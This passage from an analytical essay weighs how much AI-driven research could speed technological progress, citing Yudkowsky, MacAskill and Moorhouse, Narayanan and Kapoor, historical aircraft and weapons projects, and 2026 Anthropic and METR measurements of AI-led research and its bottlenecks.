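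Yudkowsky argues more convincingly that investors would have more reason to pay for faster instruments and robots if machines made thinking plentiful. Many laboratories close at night, which suggests that researchers' time is scarcer than equipment time. This is persuasive for idle equipment, but in a biology laboratory the cells may keep growing overnight. Yudkowsky concedes that building new instruments takes much longer than rewriting a program. High-energy physics would therefore gain much less from faster thinkers than pure mathematics would.

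In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), the philosophers William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse make a more general case that AI that can do the work of human researchers would probably drive very rapid technological development. They estimate that the total cognitive work done by AI is growing more than 500 times as fast as the human total, and they think a century of progress within a decade is plausible. Their argument is a good answer to Thorstad, because an enormous increase in research effort could outweigh sharply diminishing returns. In the earlier example, a million researchers were still about 32 times as fast as one when a was only 0.25. The argument is a weaker answer to Kelly, because more researchers do not automatically bring more laboratories.

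AI research should be one of the easiest fields to compress, since its experiments run on computers. *Takeoff speeds presentation at Anthropic* argues that many ways of improving an existing model depend mainly on researchers having clever ideas. More thinking could then speed up progress even without much more computing power for experiments. Anthropic partly disagrees, saying that large-scale research progress depends mostly on tools and resources, which determine how many experiments researchers can run and how quickly. If so, even AI research has a substantial bottleneck that more copies would not remove, especially since the copies and the experiments need the same computers.

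### From invention to use

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think the longest delays come after the research. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they distinguish between inventing a method, turning it into products, and getting people to use those products. Adoption is especially slow where mistakes are dangerous. Their example of slow adoption is the electric motor, which took about forty years after Edison's first central station to produce large gains in productivity, because factory owners had to reorganise their buildings and work.

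Much of the history of aircraft supports them. The F-22, for example, entered service 15 years after its prototype flew. The atomic bomb was an exception. The government that paid for it was also its only customer, and used it three weeks after the first test. Millions of von Neumanns would therefore probably shorten a secret government project more than they would shorten the spread of a new technology through ordinary hospitals or factories.

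### Measurements from 2026

In September 2026, Anthropic published a measure of automation that grades research tasks from level 0, where no AI is used, to level 5, where AI works with no human involved. According to Raj, Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development, meaning it completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. In February the figure was under 1%. Claude did not work fully autonomously in any area Anthropic measured.

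The rise is impressive, but Anthropic's own model produced the ratings. IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) reports that the company sorted about 15,000 tasks from its internal records for July into several hundred categories. Claude then investigated how people and AI carried out the tasks, and a separate Claude assigned the levels. The share of tasks that AI leads also differs from p, because the index does not show which tasks were delaying the next model.

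Anthropic's figures on output are also hard to convert into time. The typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but the company says this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain. In March, 130 of its research staff responded to a survey, and their median estimate was that they produced about four times as much with Mythos Preview as they would have without AI. Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower.

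METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, studied how quickly Anthropic was improving its models. Globaia, a secondary source, says METR used Anthropic's internal data and interviews between August and October 2026. METR thought progress on well-specified tasks was about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times. It guessed that AI caused about 80% of the speed-up.

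If AI caused 80% of a doubling, it alone made progress about 1.8 times as fast. With the affected work going four times as fast, the formula then gives a p of about 0.6. Even if the same tasks took no time, progress would be only about 2.5 times as fast as before. This illustration is rough because it combines a staff survey from March with METR's later guess. The limit would also rise if AI took over more kinds of work.

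Evidence from outside the AI companies shows a similar gap. Demirer, Musolff and Yang, in research that MIT Sloan described in September 2026, found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%. Downloads did not rise to match. As with the early jets, the size of the gain depends on which end point is measured.

Some individual jobs have gone much faster. According to Anthropic, in April 2026 Claude made over 800 fixes that cut one class of errors by a factor of a thousand. The engineer overseeing the work estimated that it would have taken a person four years. Anthropic gives the fixes as an example of work that nobody would otherwise have done, so the four years are not time saved in the sense used for the historical projects.

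The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that faster coding has also made human review the bottleneck at Anthropic, which the company calls a textbook case of Amdahl's law. Anthropic has responded by having Claude review proposed changes too. It found that this review, when applied to past changes, would have caught about a third of the bugs behind earlier incidents on its website. The company could go faster by dropping human review, but it would then have to accept the errors Claude misses or rely on another check.
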